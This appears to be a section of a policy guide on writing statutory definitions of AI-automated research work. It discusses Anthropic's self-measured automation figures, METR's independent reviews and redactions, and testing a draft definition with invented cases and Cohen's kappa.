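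If a benchmark's maintainers keep removing tasks that AI has mastered from its fixed set, its score can stay low even as people hand more of their work to AI. Epoch AI removed one such task, making a simple chart, because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. The illustrative benchmark retests older models on each new set so readers can see when the tasks have become harder.

### Changing the judge

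Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed an index of how much AI research is done by AI. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), the company measured its own research using about 15,000 tasks drawn from its internal records for July. Claude investigated how people and AI had done each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned a level of automation.

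In August, Claude did none of the measured work fully autonomously. It led 26% of the work, meaning it did most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervised, and it at least collaborated on more than 90%. An auditor applying the statute to Anthropic could start from 0% or 26%, depending on whether supervision counts as intervention, but neither figure would meet the statute's definition. A headline writer could cite the 90% figure instead. Anthropic's sample is closer than OpenAI's to the work the statute covers, but a Claude model judged Claude's work. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators check these figures.

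Outside reviewers may also demand more evidence than a company does. METR (2026) reviewed the section on AI research in Anthropic's February risk report and found inadequate support for its conclusion. One problem was a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked that AI could greatly speed up research long before it replaced every researcher.

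This objection applies to all four drafts. METR later found that Anthropic's models had been improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. A lawmaker worried about the speed of progress should measure it, because a company could double its pace with a person still involved in every project.

The public may be unable to check even an independent panel's verdict. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic used its right to redact most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The capability draft requires the panel to publish its reasons but has no rule for secret evidence. It could let the panel withhold the details and say which conclusions depended on them, as METR did.

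Even the forecast question requires careful reading. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports the 25% unaided success rate for serving code as a 75% failure rate, although some of that 75% may have succeeded with help. An administrator who relied on such coverage could misjudge a question about failures. The 79% and 25% rates also cover eleven weeks, so they could not settle a question about October alone.

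### Trying a draft on invented cases

A drafter can find many of these problems before using a definition by having two people separately apply it to 20 invented cases, with only the text to guide them. For the statute, each case could describe one task, and the readers would decide whether an agent completed it without human intervention. About half the cases should be likely yeses, and several should be borderline. Someone other than the drafter should write the cases, because the drafter will tend to overlook the same gaps twice.

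Suppose the readers agree on 17 of the 20. The first says yes to ten and the second to eleven. Cohen's kappa corrects their 85% agreement for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The chance that both say yes at random is 0.5 × 0.55, and the chance that both say no is 0.5 × 0.45. Together these make 0.5, so

κ = (0.85 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.7

The readers therefore achieved 70% of the possible agreement beyond chance. A kappa of 1 would mean perfect agreement, and 0 would mean no more than chance. A kappa of 0.7 counts as "substantial" on a widely used scale, but the scale's categories are arbitrary. With only 20 cases, a rough 95% interval runs from about 0.4 to 1. A trial with mostly easy noes can also mislead. If each reader said yes to only two cases and they agreed on 18, kappa would be 0.44, even though they agreed more often than in this trial.

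The disagreements are more useful than the number. They might look like this:

| Invented case | First reader | Second reader | What the draft left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent repairs and tests a broken pipeline, then asks an engineer for permission to deploy the fix | No | Yes | Whether permission is an intervention |
| An agent fails, a researcher rewrites the instructions, and a new run succeeds unaided | No | Yes | Whether two runs make one task |
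| An agent runs an experiment properly and finds that the researcher's idea does not work | Yes | No | Whether "complete" requires a good result |

The pipeline case closely resembles something Anthropic says Claude has done, according to The Rundown AI. The case also matters because, if permission counted as an intervention, a developer could game the definition and stay below 50% by having someone click "approve" at the end of every task.

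The drafter could add this to the first clause: "Human intervention means giving information, correcting work or changing instructions after an agent starts. Giving permission alone is not intervention. Runs with the same goal count as one task. An experiment is complete when it gives a reliable answer, whether or not the idea worked." The answer would then be yes for the first and third cases and no for the second.

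Two new readers should try the new wording on 20 new cases, because the original pair now know what the drafter meant. If the new readers still disagree about whether an answer is "reliable", the drafter can add a test for reliability or leave that judgment to the auditor. Even perfect agreement would not show that the definition captures the intended concept.
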